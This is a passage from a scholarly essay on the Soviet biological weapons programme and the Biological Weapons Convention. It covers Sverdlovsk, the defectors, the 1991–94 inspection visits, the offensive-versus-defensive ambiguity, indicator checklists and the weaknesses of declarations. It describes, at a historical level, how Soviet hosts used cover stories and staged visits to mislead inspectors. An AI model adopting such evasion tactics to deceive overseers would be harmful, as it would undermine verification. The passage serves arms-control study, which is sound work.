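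Parts of the anti-plague system were less involved. Zilinskas regards the system's overall role in the offensive programme as minor, and the institutes in Irkutsk and Stavropol seem to have done little military work of any kind. It is also unclear how far Problem 5 extended into offensive work, according to *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program (1973-1992)* (2011), a list of code names compiled for NTI.

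The anti-plague system trained Defence Ministry scientists to handle very dangerous pathogens safely. Zilinskas counts this training as a contribution to both the weapons programme and defence, because the same people could use the skill for either.

### What other governments heard

The BWC entered into force in March 1975, and members then had nine months to get rid of any biological weapons. On 24 June 1975 the Soviet representative at the disarmament conference in Geneva announced that his country had ratified the treaty. He said the Soviet Union had never had an offensive biological weapons programme and therefore had no stocks to destroy.

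The first claim was false, because the Soviet Union had begun its offensive programme almost half a century earlier, in 1928, and had developed weapons from several pathogens before it signed the treaty. The statement also differed from the cover stories that officials used at home. A government relying on the protective exception might have admitted holding dangerous agents and explained that it needed them to test vaccines. The Soviet representative in Geneva instead denied that there was anything to explain.

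The denial was hard to withdraw later. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information on biological weapons with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had such weapons, and the Foreign Ministry dropped the idea. Hoffman found a record of this disagreement in the papers of a Central Committee official.

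By then the Soviet government had also begun to declare some of its biological facilities. On 13 October 1987 it sent the United Nations a list of sites, as part of the yearly declarations that BWC members had agreed to in 1986. Zilinskas gives the ten Health Ministry institutes on the list. They include Gamaleya and the two other leading Problem 5 institutes, four anti-plague institutes, and a station in Georgia, one of roughly 80 in the anti-plague system. He takes the list as official evidence that the anti-plague system played a substantial part in biological defence.

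The list was fairly accurate about Problem 5. The two anti-plague institutes it left out, in Almaty and Stavropol, had done little for the defence programme. But it included the Volgograd institute, which had by then been working with Biopreparat on weapons for four years. Another government could have read the entry, confirmed that the institute studied dangerous diseases, and been reassured, even though the institute was breaking the treaty.

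It is less clear what the Soviet Union declared about Biopreparat. Zilinskas's table covers only institutes under the Health Ministry, so it does not show whether Obolensk, Koltsovo or the other Biopreparat sites appeared elsewhere in the declaration. The government must have either hidden them by leaving them out or listed them as peaceful or defensive, since it was still denying that it had a weapons programme. Either way, a foreign reader could not have learned from the declaration what Biopreparat was for.

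### How much did the exception matter?

The protective exception cannot have caused the Soviet programme, which began 47 years before the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union was also presenting the programme as defensive before the treaty existed. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that if enemies used bacteriological weapons, the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use them too. Owning such weapons was still lawful, yet Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin regarded the remark as a gross indiscretion. It wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had these weapons and that the Soviet Union was just protecting itself.

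The exception does not explain the expansion of the 1970s either. Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision to expand: the existing programme, a civilian biotechnology industry that could provide cover, scientists who wanted new technology, a military that wanted new weapons, rivalry with the United States and China, and a good chance of keeping the programme secret. The treaty's permission for defensive work is not among them. Because the archives are closed, nobody can rule out that an official once recommended using it as an excuse, but the other factors seem sufficient to explain the decision.

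Two of the six factors do concern concealment, and the exception could have made a difference to these. A legal excuse for keeping pathogens made Soviet leaders more likely to think they would not be caught, and so more willing to break the treaty. But Zilinskas emphasises a different cover, the civilian industry that made drugs and food supplements. If the drafters had banned all military work on biological defence, Biopreparat could still have posed as a pharmaceutical organisation, and Ekology could still have hidden behind the Agriculture Ministry's work on animal disease. The anti-plague system would also still have existed, because the country had plague. To remove all these covers, the treaty would have had to ban much of medicine and farming.

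The lack of inspectors mattered more, because a claim to be developing vaccines is easy to maintain when no outsider can visit the laboratory, read its records or interview its staff. The Soviet representative could make his statement in 1975 knowing that the convention gave no one the power to check it. Secrecy at home also helped protect the claim, since employees with doubts had no free press, parliamentary oversight or independent courts through which to raise them. A government with that much control could probably have maintained a much less plausible claim.

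The exception made it harder to tell lawful work from violations, mainly at the research stage. Because states may lawfully study dangerous pathogens, finding one in a Soviet laboratory would not have proved a violation. In a booklet from the 1980s, the US Defense Intelligence Agency called peaceful and military research on disease "virtually indistinguishable" and said that this made treaty violations extremely difficult to identify. Medical research causes some of the same difficulty, but only the claim of defence could explain why generals were giving the orders and why the results were secret, so Biopreparat needed that claim as well as the civilian story.

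The exception also helped the Soviet government run a large defence programme under military command without breaking the treaty. That programme supplied strains, data and trained people to the offensive one. A public health service would have collected many of the same microbes, but it might not have had standing orders to report the most virulent ones to the Defence Ministry.

This ambiguity did not extend to production. Alibek and Handelman write that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of one agent and dozens of tons of others. Alibek's figures may be too high, but even a small fraction of those amounts would fail the types and quantities test, and the exception does not cover munitions. The cover story for the factories and the stockpile worked only as long as outsiders could not see inside. Any outsider who had measured the equipment at Stepnogorsk would have had good reason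 to reject it.

The American record after 1969 also suggests that the exception alone is not enough to produce a programme like the Soviet one. The United States relied on the same clause, and some of its secret projects, such as Clear Vision, probably went beyond what the treaty allows, but there is no good evidence that it rebuilt a biological arsenal. The two countries differed in what their leaders wanted and in how likely the press was to discover secret work.

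The Russian government now describes the entire Soviet programme as defensive, the same explanation that Biopreparat staff once gave to curious local officials. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. After Vladimir Putin came to power, according to Zilinskas, Russian officials returned to the position that all the work had been defensive and that the convention had permitted it.

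## How was the Soviet programme exposed?

Russia can still call the Soviet programme defensive partly because the evidence against it emerged piecemeal over about fifteen years and mostly concerned the civilian organisation Biopreparat. Until 1992, Soviet officials could explain away nearly every piece as public health or protective work.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, fell ill with anthrax, a disease that mainly affects grazing animals. The Western press reported the outbreak early in 1980, which prompted American intelligence officers to re-examine satellite images and intercepted signals they had collected the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation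 called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was somewhat plausible. Anthrax had infected livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it south of the city that spring. Health workers had put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned the meat they confiscated at road checkpoints. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that 64 people had died, all of them intestinal cases.

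Western experts were divided. American government agencies held that the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson of Harvard and several other scientists who met the physicians found their account plausible but thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of the outbreak. In FRONTLINE's television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former British intelligence officer recalled that suspicions about Soviet compliance met a good deal of "cold water" in the 1980s.

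Autopsies could show whether the victims had swallowed the bacteria or breathed them in. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the city's pathologists still had notes and tissue from their autopsies. They published their findings after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, Meselson (1993) told American defence specialists that the evidence pointed to inhalation.

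By then Meselson was leading a field study in the city, later published as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). His team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, using gravestones, pathologists' notes, a government list drawn up to compensate the families, and interviews with relatives. They then worked out where each person had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 57 had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

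Airport weather records showed that the date was Monday 2 April, when the wind blew along this line for most of the day. It seldom did so again that month. Five reservists who lived and worked elsewhere, and who later caught the disease, also started classes at a neighbouring army base that Monday.

The study established how the outbreak began, but Meselson and colleagues said that what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing remained to be learned. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. A vaccine laboratory could plausibly hold that much, and officials at the site had told Russian journalists that in 1979 they were developing a better anthrax vaccine. However, the site may have held more than escaped. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, found no sign of genetic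 engineering in bacterial DNA from two victims. That does not settle the purpose of the work either, since a natural strain can be used to test a vaccine or to fill a weapon.

Ken Alibek is the main source for the claim that Compound 19 produced weapons. He made it in *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, a FRONTLINE interview under his original name, and also said that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system. FRONTLINE added that Western inspectors had never been able to visit the site.

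### Pasechnik's defection

While visiting France in late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to Zilinskas, British intelligence confirmed his identity and flew him to England within hours.

Pasechnik could describe his own institute in detail, but he had pieced together the wider purpose from top-secret papers. He told The Spectator (1993) that nobody had directly explained why the institute existed, and that he learned only after defecting that its work broke a treaty. His staff studied how to make disease agents more useful to the military. They worked with harmless vaccine strains because the institute was in the middle of a city, so an inspector who took samples might have found only what a vaccine laboratory would normally contain.

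British officials at first treated Pasechnik's information with caution because few people in the West had heard of him, according to The Guardian (2001). But it fitted the intelligence they already had. David Kelly, then head of microbiology at Britain's Porton Down laboratory, took part in all the later visits and described them in the Verification Yearbook (2002). He writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of intelligence on a Soviet offensive programme. Senior politicians took notice only after Pasechnik's testimony. President George Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, then challenged Gorbachev directly, without making the accusation public.

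The Soviet response was mixed. Alibek drafted a decree to end Biopreparat's work on offensive weapons, and the Kremlin returned it on 5 May 1990. According to Alibek and Handelman, someone had added a paragraph ordering Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready for further production. General Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's head, remarked that "everyone gets to do what he wants to do". Alibek used the first part of the decree to have a test chamber at Stepnogorsk demolished, while a colleague authorised new railway cars for mobile production plants.

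### The visits of January 1991

Under continued pressure, Gorbachev invited the two governments to send a joint team to Biopreparat. Negotiators first had to agree on the number of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, the vaccinations it needed and what it could record. The delay gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

Kelly and Alibek, who were on opposite sides, give different accounts of how the sites were chosen. Kelly writes that the visitors wanted places Pasechnik had known well. Alibek says he chose which institutes to sacrifice, and kept the team away from Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk because their large fermenters would have been unmistakable evidence. Both may be right, since the two sides had to agree on the list. The Defence Ministry refused to open any military site.

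Fifteen visitors arrived in mid-January and spent two days at the first institute, in Lyubuchany, which did mostly theoretical and defensive work. Their hosts wasted as much of that time as they could. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, the director lectured for most of the morning, and a large lunch followed.

At Obolensk the visitors found heavily insulated laboratories and chambers for testing airborne particles. The director, General Nikolai Urakov, told them they could go anywhere, but warned that "biodefense work involves very hazardous organisms" and that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. But Alibek had ordered the whole institute disinfected the weekend before. According to Kelly, the hosts used the quarantine rule to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers.

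Christopher Davis, who led the British group, pointed on a map to a building that contained a new chamber for explosive tests. His guide said he had lost the key to one room, then that the light bulb had burnt out. When Davis took out a torch, the guide tried to grab it. Davis eventually saw dents in the walls near the door, which he took to be marks from explosions. The guide said that builders had made them with hammers while fitting a badly made door.

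Alibek had prepared a different answer. Staff were supposed to admit that they used explosives and say that they were studying how airborne agents behave in order to protect Soviet soldiers. The CIA later justified Clear Vision, its tests of copied Soviet bomblets, in much the same way. The prepared answer would have been much harder to refute than the story about hammers, because it explained the dents and claimed a lawful purpose.

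By Alibek's account, the team at Koltsovo, in Siberia, walked past steel fermenters larger than any a Western company would use to make vaccines. The hosts kept the team on the ground floor of one of the main laboratory buildings, below the floors where scientists worked on dangerous viruses. More seriously, technical staff admitted that they were doing research on smallpox, which by then only two laboratories in the world, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to hold. Senior officials contradicted their staff but, Kelly reports, could not properly explain why smallpox was there or what they were doing with related viruses in a test chamber.

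The visitors asked to take samples. Alibek replied that the work on dangerous strains was defensive and that nobody was hiding it, but that he had no authority to let samples leave the country. He said he would ask Moscow if they were willing to wait for an answer, and they let the matter drop. He was relieved that they had not brought equipment that could detect viral DNA.

Before the visit to Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the Soviet hosts had removed most of the evidence, but they left a milling machine that was too heavy to move. The deputy director said it was for grinding salt. Officials described the test chambers as agricultural equipment.

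### Why the visitors had no proof

Davis told Alibek over dinner at Obolensk that the team did not believe a word it was hearing. Two weeks after the team left, Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the visitors had grown suspicious but could prove nothing. Kelly comes close to agreeing with that report, as he thinks this and the later visits confirmed British and American intelligence assessments without producing a "smoking gun".

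The hosts relied heavily on the defensive explanation. Everything the visitors saw could have had a lawful use in protective research, so the hosts only had to keep them from learning the actual use. The team could not examine documents, took no samples from Koltsovo, and saw no munitions or stocks of agent.

The oversized fermenters were the best physical evidence, because they raised the question of whether the quantities were justified under the treaty. But large capacity alone does not show what a plant has produced. The false explanations were also evidence, since scientists who had really been testing masks would not have needed to invent a story about hammers. These explanations gave the two governments good reason to keep asking questions, but other members of the convention would have had to take the visitors' word for what the scientists had said.

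### Alibek changes sides

The one-sided invitation became an exchange. In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites, three of which had contributed to the offensive programme that Nixon closed. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they saw derelict lines for filling weapons and crumbling storage bunkers. The Soviet side claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly dismisses this as an attempt to match Western complaints. The condition of the buildings supports him, although an old weapons plant left standing can look suspicious to a government that wants to find evidence of a violation.

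Alibek left for the United States in 1992. He knew far more about Biopreparat as a whole than Pasechnik did, and he had helped to run the deception in January 1991. He could therefore tell the visitors which answers had been lies. His account also supported that of Pasechnik, whom some officials had been reluctant to trust.

### Yeltsin's admission

Zilinskas writes that on 19 April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the biological weapons programme had continued for about twenty years in violation of the convention, and ordered its closure. His admission was the strongest piece of evidence, because he had no obvious reason to invent a violation by his own country. Kelly thinks that the foreign visits encouraged Yeltsin to make the admission.

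Yeltsin had also been the Sverdlovsk region's Communist Party chief in 1979, when the outbreak occurred. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the phrase could cover defensive research as well as weapons. By September the head of his disarmament committee was publicly doubting that the infection had come from the military site.

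The Defence Ministry undermined the order to close the programme. According to Zilinskas, the ministry kept its biological institutes running and their work secret. In August 1992, after defectors supplied more information about the Leningrad institute, the British and American governments protested again.

### The trilateral agreement

On 14 September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that became known as the trilateral agreement. According to the statement, Russia had ended offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three governments planned working groups on subjects ranging from past programmes to scientific exchanges. They left procedures for visiting military sites to later talks.

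The first test was a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute that November. The panel was made up of prominent Russian academics, but they watched while the British and American observers asked the questions. The panel concluded that nothing improper was going on. The observers thought the inquiry was superficial and were unhappy about the work still under way at the institute.

British and American teams then visited Pokrov and Berdsk between 5 and 16 October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk between 10 and 21 January 1994, according to a later British government answer to Parliament (Hansard 1999). At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found signs of activity after 1975 that were hard to reconcile with peaceful work, including large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines. The space for filling lines mattered most, because the convention's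 exception for protective work does not cover weapons, but it was weaker evidence than a working line would have been.

The rules limited what the teams could learn. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundaries, so seeing an institute next door counted as a separate visit, and the teams had to give up another site to do it. Later rules restricted each visit to two days.

Russia insisted on return visits, and in February and March 1994 its experts went to three American sites and one in Britain. At Vigo, Indiana, they saw the ruins of a wartime anthrax plant that now belonged to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets there and at its site in Groton, Connecticut, and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The British site was Evans Medical in Liverpool, which the Russians suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax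 vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. It showed the Russians around without much difficulty.

The visits to Pfizer, part of the effort to investigate the secret Soviet programme, made it harder to give the convention any inspectors. Kelly writes that the American drug industry's hostile reaction to the visits contributed to the US rejection of the draft verification protocol in 2001.

The trilateral process stalled because Russia would not let the visitors into the military institutes, which were the core of the programme. Biopreparat was only its outer part. Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their own former programmes in 1994, but Russia's presentation that October fell well short of what they expected in return. The three sides also failed to agree on visits to facilities outside their own territories. They held no more meetings after 1995, and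 nobody answered a letter that the Russian foreign minister sent to Washington in April 1996. Russian refusals were the main reason the process ended, but the other two governments had also lost interest, partly because they had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed.

The visits brought some change. Workers dismantled equipment at Obolensk, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk were put to other uses, though Kelly is unsure how much of this was due to the visits. A shortage of money also pushed Obolensk towards civilian work. Many of the directors who had run the secret research kept their jobs.

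### Present accusations

Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to calling all the Soviet work defensive. In a newspaper article in February 2012, Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the arms of the more distant future, and his defence minister promised to carry out the article's proposals. Zilinskas argues that it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that would not violate the convention, and fears that the closed military institutes could support a new programme. Putin's mention of such weapons is weak evidence of a programme, and Zilinskas concedes that outsiders cannot know what the institutes have been doing.

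The US State Department has gone further, assessing in its annual compliance reports since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the convention. The department has published too little of the underlying intelligence for outsiders to check this assessment. Russia denies the charge and has accused the United States of supporting military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington says are for public health. In November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate the laboratories.

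### Seventeen years

Yeltsin admitted the violation seventeen years after the convention came into force and thirteen years after people began dying in Sverdlovsk. In November 1994, Meselson's team published its proof that the spores had come from Compound 19. Exposure came faster once an insider had talked, as Yeltsin's admission came about two and a half years after Pasechnik defected.

The convention's own procedures did almost nothing to expose the programme. The Security Council did not investigate, and the Soviet declaration of 1987 did not reveal the weapons work. The visits of the 1990s were a special arrangement among three governments. The visitors confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites he had described, but they relied on him, satellite images and later Alibek to know where to look. Kelly doubts that the Soviet Union would have allowed any such investigation before its final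 years.

A right to inspect quickly might have ended the argument over tainted meat in 1979. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had confirmed anthrax by 11 April, and foreign pathologists who examined the bodies could have seen that the victims had inhaled it. Inspectors would have found it much harder to establish the purpose of Compound 19, because its staff could have given them the same vaccine explanation they later gave journalists. No insider has yet described the work of the military institutes as Pasechnik and Alibek described Biopreparat's.

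## Can outsiders tell whether defensive work is defensive?

In 1970 Milton Leitenberg, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, looked for features that separate offensive from defensive research on biological weapons. He had worked in a laboratory and thought such features might exist. But he found that his verdict on any single project depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's overall programme. More than thirty years later, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, he conceded that this reasoning was circular, which "significantly undercut its value".

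### The problem of intent

Leitenberg had called the deciding factor "intent", and many others came to use the same word. At a 1988 hearing of three congressional subcommittees on a planned Army test laboratory, the witnesses agreed that the researcher's intention was the main difference between permitted and prohibited work. The international lawyer Richard Falk had objected in 1984 that such a rule both invites abuse and conceals it. Tom Dashiell, who helped administer the American defence programme at the Pentagon, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write.

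Outsiders cannot observe a programme's purpose, so they have to infer it from its projects. But if analysts need to know the purpose before they can classify the projects as offensive or defensive, the projects cannot serve as evidence of that purpose. The analysts end up with the suspicion they started with, and may feel surer of it because they have looked at so many projects.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence. It multiplies the earlier odds that a programme is offensive by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence is if the programme is offensive divided by how likely it is if the programme is defensive. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an offensive programme at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns of a vaccine experiment that nine out of ten programmes of either sort would carry out. The ratio is one, so the chance stays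 at 20 per cent, and a hundred similar experiments would not change it. If the analyst instead finds a line for filling munitions, which half of offensive programmes but only one in 500 defensive programmes would have, the ratio is 250 and the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

Much research on dangerous pathogens is about as likely in a defensive programme as in an offensive one. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that scientists at Koltsovo had combined genetic material from two viruses as a step towards a weapon. Officials at the institute admitted the experiment but said they were trying to make a better vaccine. Leitenberg points out that an American Army laboratory did closely related work for vaccines, and that civilian researchers worldwide use the same technique. He concludes that nobody could settle the dispute from the two claims alone.

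Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto, two critics of the American programme, examined 329 projects that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986. They identified 86 as the most explicitly offensive and listed ways an attacker might use them. But their book did not explain the criteria in enough detail for others to repeat the exercise, and Leitenberg repeatedly asked them for a fuller account without getting one. A reader who distrusted the Pentagon could take the 86 projects as proof that the work was offensive, while a manager of the programme could say that any serious defence would include them. Chinese military authors have treated American defensive research as a latent weapons capability, much as American officials treated Chinese research.

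Outsiders can avoid circular reasoning about a project's purpose by using evidence that does not come from the research itself. Alibek said he knew the purpose of the Koltsovo work because he had been in charge when it was planned. He may be wrong, but his testimony is separate from the evidence of the experiment. Orders, budgets and staff testimony can also help, though a government hiding a weapons programme will try hardest to conceal them.

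### Where the programmes diverge

Colonel David Huxsoll, the Army laboratory commander who testified to the Senate in 1989, was more optimistic. He drew a diagram in which offensive and defensive work begin with the same basic research and then separate. A vaccine developer tries to weaken or kill the agent, makes modest amounts and seeks approval from the drug regulator. A weapons developer needs far larger amounts and, eventually, a way to deliver them. A 1974 doctoral thesis on American policy had listed filled munitions, delivery vehicles and open-air tests of live agents among the things a defensive programme could not easily justify.

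Huxsoll's view is right about the later stages, because an outsider who finds tons of agent or loaded bombs can recognise an offensive programme without judging its intent. But he accepted that much early research serves both offensive and defensive purposes, and when the committee's staff questioned him, he too seems to have relied on the programme's intent. The US government has since made the distinction in his diagram less clear by defending small-scale production, and even the copying of a bomblet, as ways to assess a threat. Some specialists with long experience of weapons programmes think the first reliable signs appear during development, before mass production. That is probably true for some activities, but defenders also build devices that release particles to test masks and detectors.

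In Iraq, the question stayed open for a long time even though inspectors had exceptional powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq at first told the inspectors that it had done biological research only for defence. It described Al-Hakam, a large site in the desert south of Baghdad, as an animal feed factory. The site had a high fence, guard towers, widely scattered buildings and underground cold stores.

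David Kelly, who had taken part in the visits to Biopreparat that January, went to Al-Hakam in September 1991 and was reasonably convinced that it was a weapons plant. Other inspectors who saw the same things were not convinced. When a team returned in 1994, Iraq's explanations of its equipment did not match the inspectors' observations or calculations, but UNSCOM's headquarters remained sharply divided into the autumn. Iraq admitted production only in July 1995. Richard Spertzel, UNSCOM's chief biological inspector, said most of the evidence was "fragmentary but collectively could not be explained except by a weapons program".

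The false cover story was a large part of that evidence. The operators of a real feed factory should be able to account for its machines, raw materials and customers, so a series of false answers is much more likely if the plant makes weapons. But a record of lying can also mislead outsiders. In 2003 American officials were sure that Iraq still had biological weapons, partly because informants said so, but it did not.

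### Two lists from 1993

Intelligence services have tried to replace general impressions with checklists. Leitenberg reproduces an unclassified list that the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center drew up in 1993. It compares about forty features of a weapons site with those of a "legitimate facility", under headings such as funding, security and safety. He thinks it distinguishes a weapons plant quite reasonably from a drug company or other commercial site.

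That comparison is easier than the one the treaty requires, because an honest defence laboratory would also match much of the weapons column. It is paid for by the army, keeps dangerous strains behind guarded doors and sells nothing. The more useful signs are those that would be surprising in such a laboratory. The ratings below are a rough judgment and do not come from the American list.

| Sign of a weapons site on the American list | Would an honest defence laboratory show it? | Value as evidence |
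|---|---|---|
| Military funding and staff | Usually | Very low |
| Guards, clearances and restricted areas | Often | Low |
| Dangerous strains and specialist safety staff | Yes, as would many public health laboratories | Very low |
| No commercial product | Usually | Very low |
| Funding larger than visible output | Sometimes, if its results are secret | Moderate |
| Raw materials that do not match output | Rarely | High, if inspectors can see the records |
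| Finished product stored in bulk under codes | Rarely | High |
| Equipment for filling weapons | No | Close to decisive |

The most useful signs of whether work is defensive concern what a laboratory produces, and outsiders usually have to enter the building to see them. Satellite images and budget documents reveal fences and military funding, but a laboratory that does only defensive work has those too.

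Adding up weak signs is also risky, because they tend to occur together. Suppose that military funding, guards and a lack of commercial products are each twice as likely at a weapons site as at a lawful one. If the three signs were independent, they would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability that a site is a weapons site from 20 per cent to 67 per cent. But all three may be present because the army runs the site. In that case they should count as one sign, and the probability should rise only to 33 per cent.

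Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published its own list the same year. It includes training troops to use biological weapons, buying delivery systems, secret medical research at military sites, vaccine stocks larger than peacetime needs, and outbreaks of diseases foreign to the region. Leitenberg says the list would always have identified the Soviet programme, including the accident at Sverdlovsk. He calls it "superindicative" because it describes everything a very large programme might do. A small or early programme would show few of the signs.

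Some of the Russian signs would also appear in countries without weapons programmes. One is the building of high-containment laboratories, which any country needs to study the most dangerous diseases safely. In 1986 Raymond Zilinskas suggested that checking such laboratories was probably the best single way to show that a country had no weapons programme. But Iraq's weapons programme had no laboratory at the highest containment level, so inspectors who checked only for those laboratories would have wrongly cleared Iraq.

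Specialists from the British, American, Swedish and Russian defence programmes told Leitenberg that openness did most to remove doubt, meaning that staff could show any foreign visitor the site and explain the work. Openness is good evidence because it is hard to fake across a whole programme. Secrecy is much weaker evidence of guilt, since governments have legitimate reasons to hide gaps in their defences, and the Soviet Union classified even its lawful defensive work. Leitenberg advises keeping intelligence agencies out of biological defence altogether, because their involvement immediately arouses suspicion and guarantees secrecy.

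### A false alarm in Germany

In June 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that monitored biological weapons research, alleged that the German armed forces' medical laboratories had moved from defensive to offensive work. Its main evidence was a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease people can catch from animals. The strain carried genes for antibiotic resistance, which an attacker would obviously want because it makes the disease harder to treat.

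The campaigners had misunderstood where the genes came from and why they were there. The German laboratory had obtained the strain from a Swedish defence laboratory with the resistance genes already in it. The genes were markers, which scientists commonly use to pick out the bacteria they have modified. Leitenberg adds that the antibiotics were not the preferred treatments for tularemia. The Sunshine Project itself later wrote that such markers were widely used and that an aggressive intention by the German forces could "surely be excluded", but it still wanted the bacteria destroyed and vaccine development stopped.

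Two of the group's other charges could be made against almost any defence programme. The group claimed that vaccine research is partly offensive because an attacker needs to protect its own troops, and that keeping samples of dangerous pathogens amounts to holding stocks from which a weapon could be made. Laboratory samples kept for vaccine research plainly pass the types and quantities test. The group also complained about research on a toxin, a charge Leitenberg considers open to dispute, depending on the detailed reasons for the work.

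Outsiders could clear the German laboratory by tracing the strain's history, because the researchers could say where they had obtained the bacteria. But their answer was persuasive partly because nobody suspected Sweden. If a Biopreparat institute had obtained the same strain from another Soviet laboratory, few Western analysts would have accepted the explanation about markers. Even with good documentation, the judgement depended partly on what outsiders believed about a national programme.

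### What members declare about defence

The convention's main regular source of information is its members' yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs). In 1991 members added a form on national defence programmes. It covers whether the state has such a programme, the programme's goals and spending, and how much of the work goes to contractors. For each main facility, it covers location, laboratory space, staff, funding, publication policy and the general nature of the work.

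These are sensible questions, and several match the better signs on the indicator lists. A reader can compare a site's budget with its publications, or notice that a laboratory has doubled its staff without explanation. But nobody checks the answers. The declarations are only a political commitment, and members face no penalty for failing to submit one. For most of the declarations' history, fewer than half of the members submitted one each year. In recent years a little over half have, but many of them let only other governments read their declarations.

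Even an open society can leave a lot out of its declarations. According to Leitenberg, the United States reported only work by the Defense Department and its contractors, and not all of that. It left out defensive research by the CIA and the Department of Energy, as well as three chambers for testing how particles spread in air. The government apparently relied on wording in the declaration form that requires detailed reporting only for facilities with "a substantial proportion" of their resources in the defence programme. Under that wording, a small secret project at a large laboratory need not be reported in detail, even though it may be the one other states would most want to know about.

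The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which its chair circulated in October 2025, treats low participation mainly as a problem of capacity. It proposes training, help from a network of experts and partial declarations as an interim step, followed by a review of the forms every five years. These measures would probably bring in more declarations from states with small health ministries and nothing to hide, but they would do little about a state that can fill in the form and chooses to mislead.

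### Visits by invitation

Some members have gone further and invited foreign experts to look at their laboratories. France proposed such peer reviews in 2011 and hosted the first in 2013, and others followed. In 2018 Georgia invited experts to the Lugar Center, an American-funded public health laboratory near Tbilisi that Russia had accused of secret weapons work. The visitors reported that the centre's activities were peaceful and that it was open about them, but Russia continued to make the accusation.

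Visits of this kind can correct honest misunderstandings, and one might have settled the German case in a day. Visitors can ask why a room is there, talk to junior staff and see whether the work fits the budget. But the host decides whom to invite and what to show, so a successful visit is evidence about only one building on one date. The BWC Working Group's draft recommends more voluntary exercises and a shared record of their lessons, but states that these exercises are no substitute for verification.

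In May 2002 John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, accused Cuba of at least a "limited offensive" research effort but gave no evidence. Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutes were open, but other governments hardly used the opportunity. That October a group organised by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research institute, spent three days visiting nine facilities. By Leitenberg's count, these included only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba had named in its submissions under the convention, and two of the four with high-containment laboratories.

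The group had said from the start that it was not conducting an inspection, and it could not show from its tour that the charge was false. Leitenberg thinks the UN or a regional organisation should have sent professional teams to all eleven within a day. By March 2004 Bolton acknowledged that the intelligence on Cuba was "problematic" and that its sources had doubtful access and reliability, but he still called the country a biological weapons threat.

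### The protocol that failed

Members began to study compulsory checks in 1991, when they asked government experts to examine verification on purely scientific and technical grounds. The experts, whose study became known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including surveys of publications, satellite monitoring, interviews and sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could be useful. In 1994 a special conference set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding text.

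Leitenberg lists fifteen countries that reported on trial inspections of real sites, among them Brazil, Britain, Germany and Iran. Dutch and Canadian officials held one at a large vaccine plant, and Canada held a practice visit at a defence research establishment. The United States made a few limited visits to its own facilities but did not publish the results.

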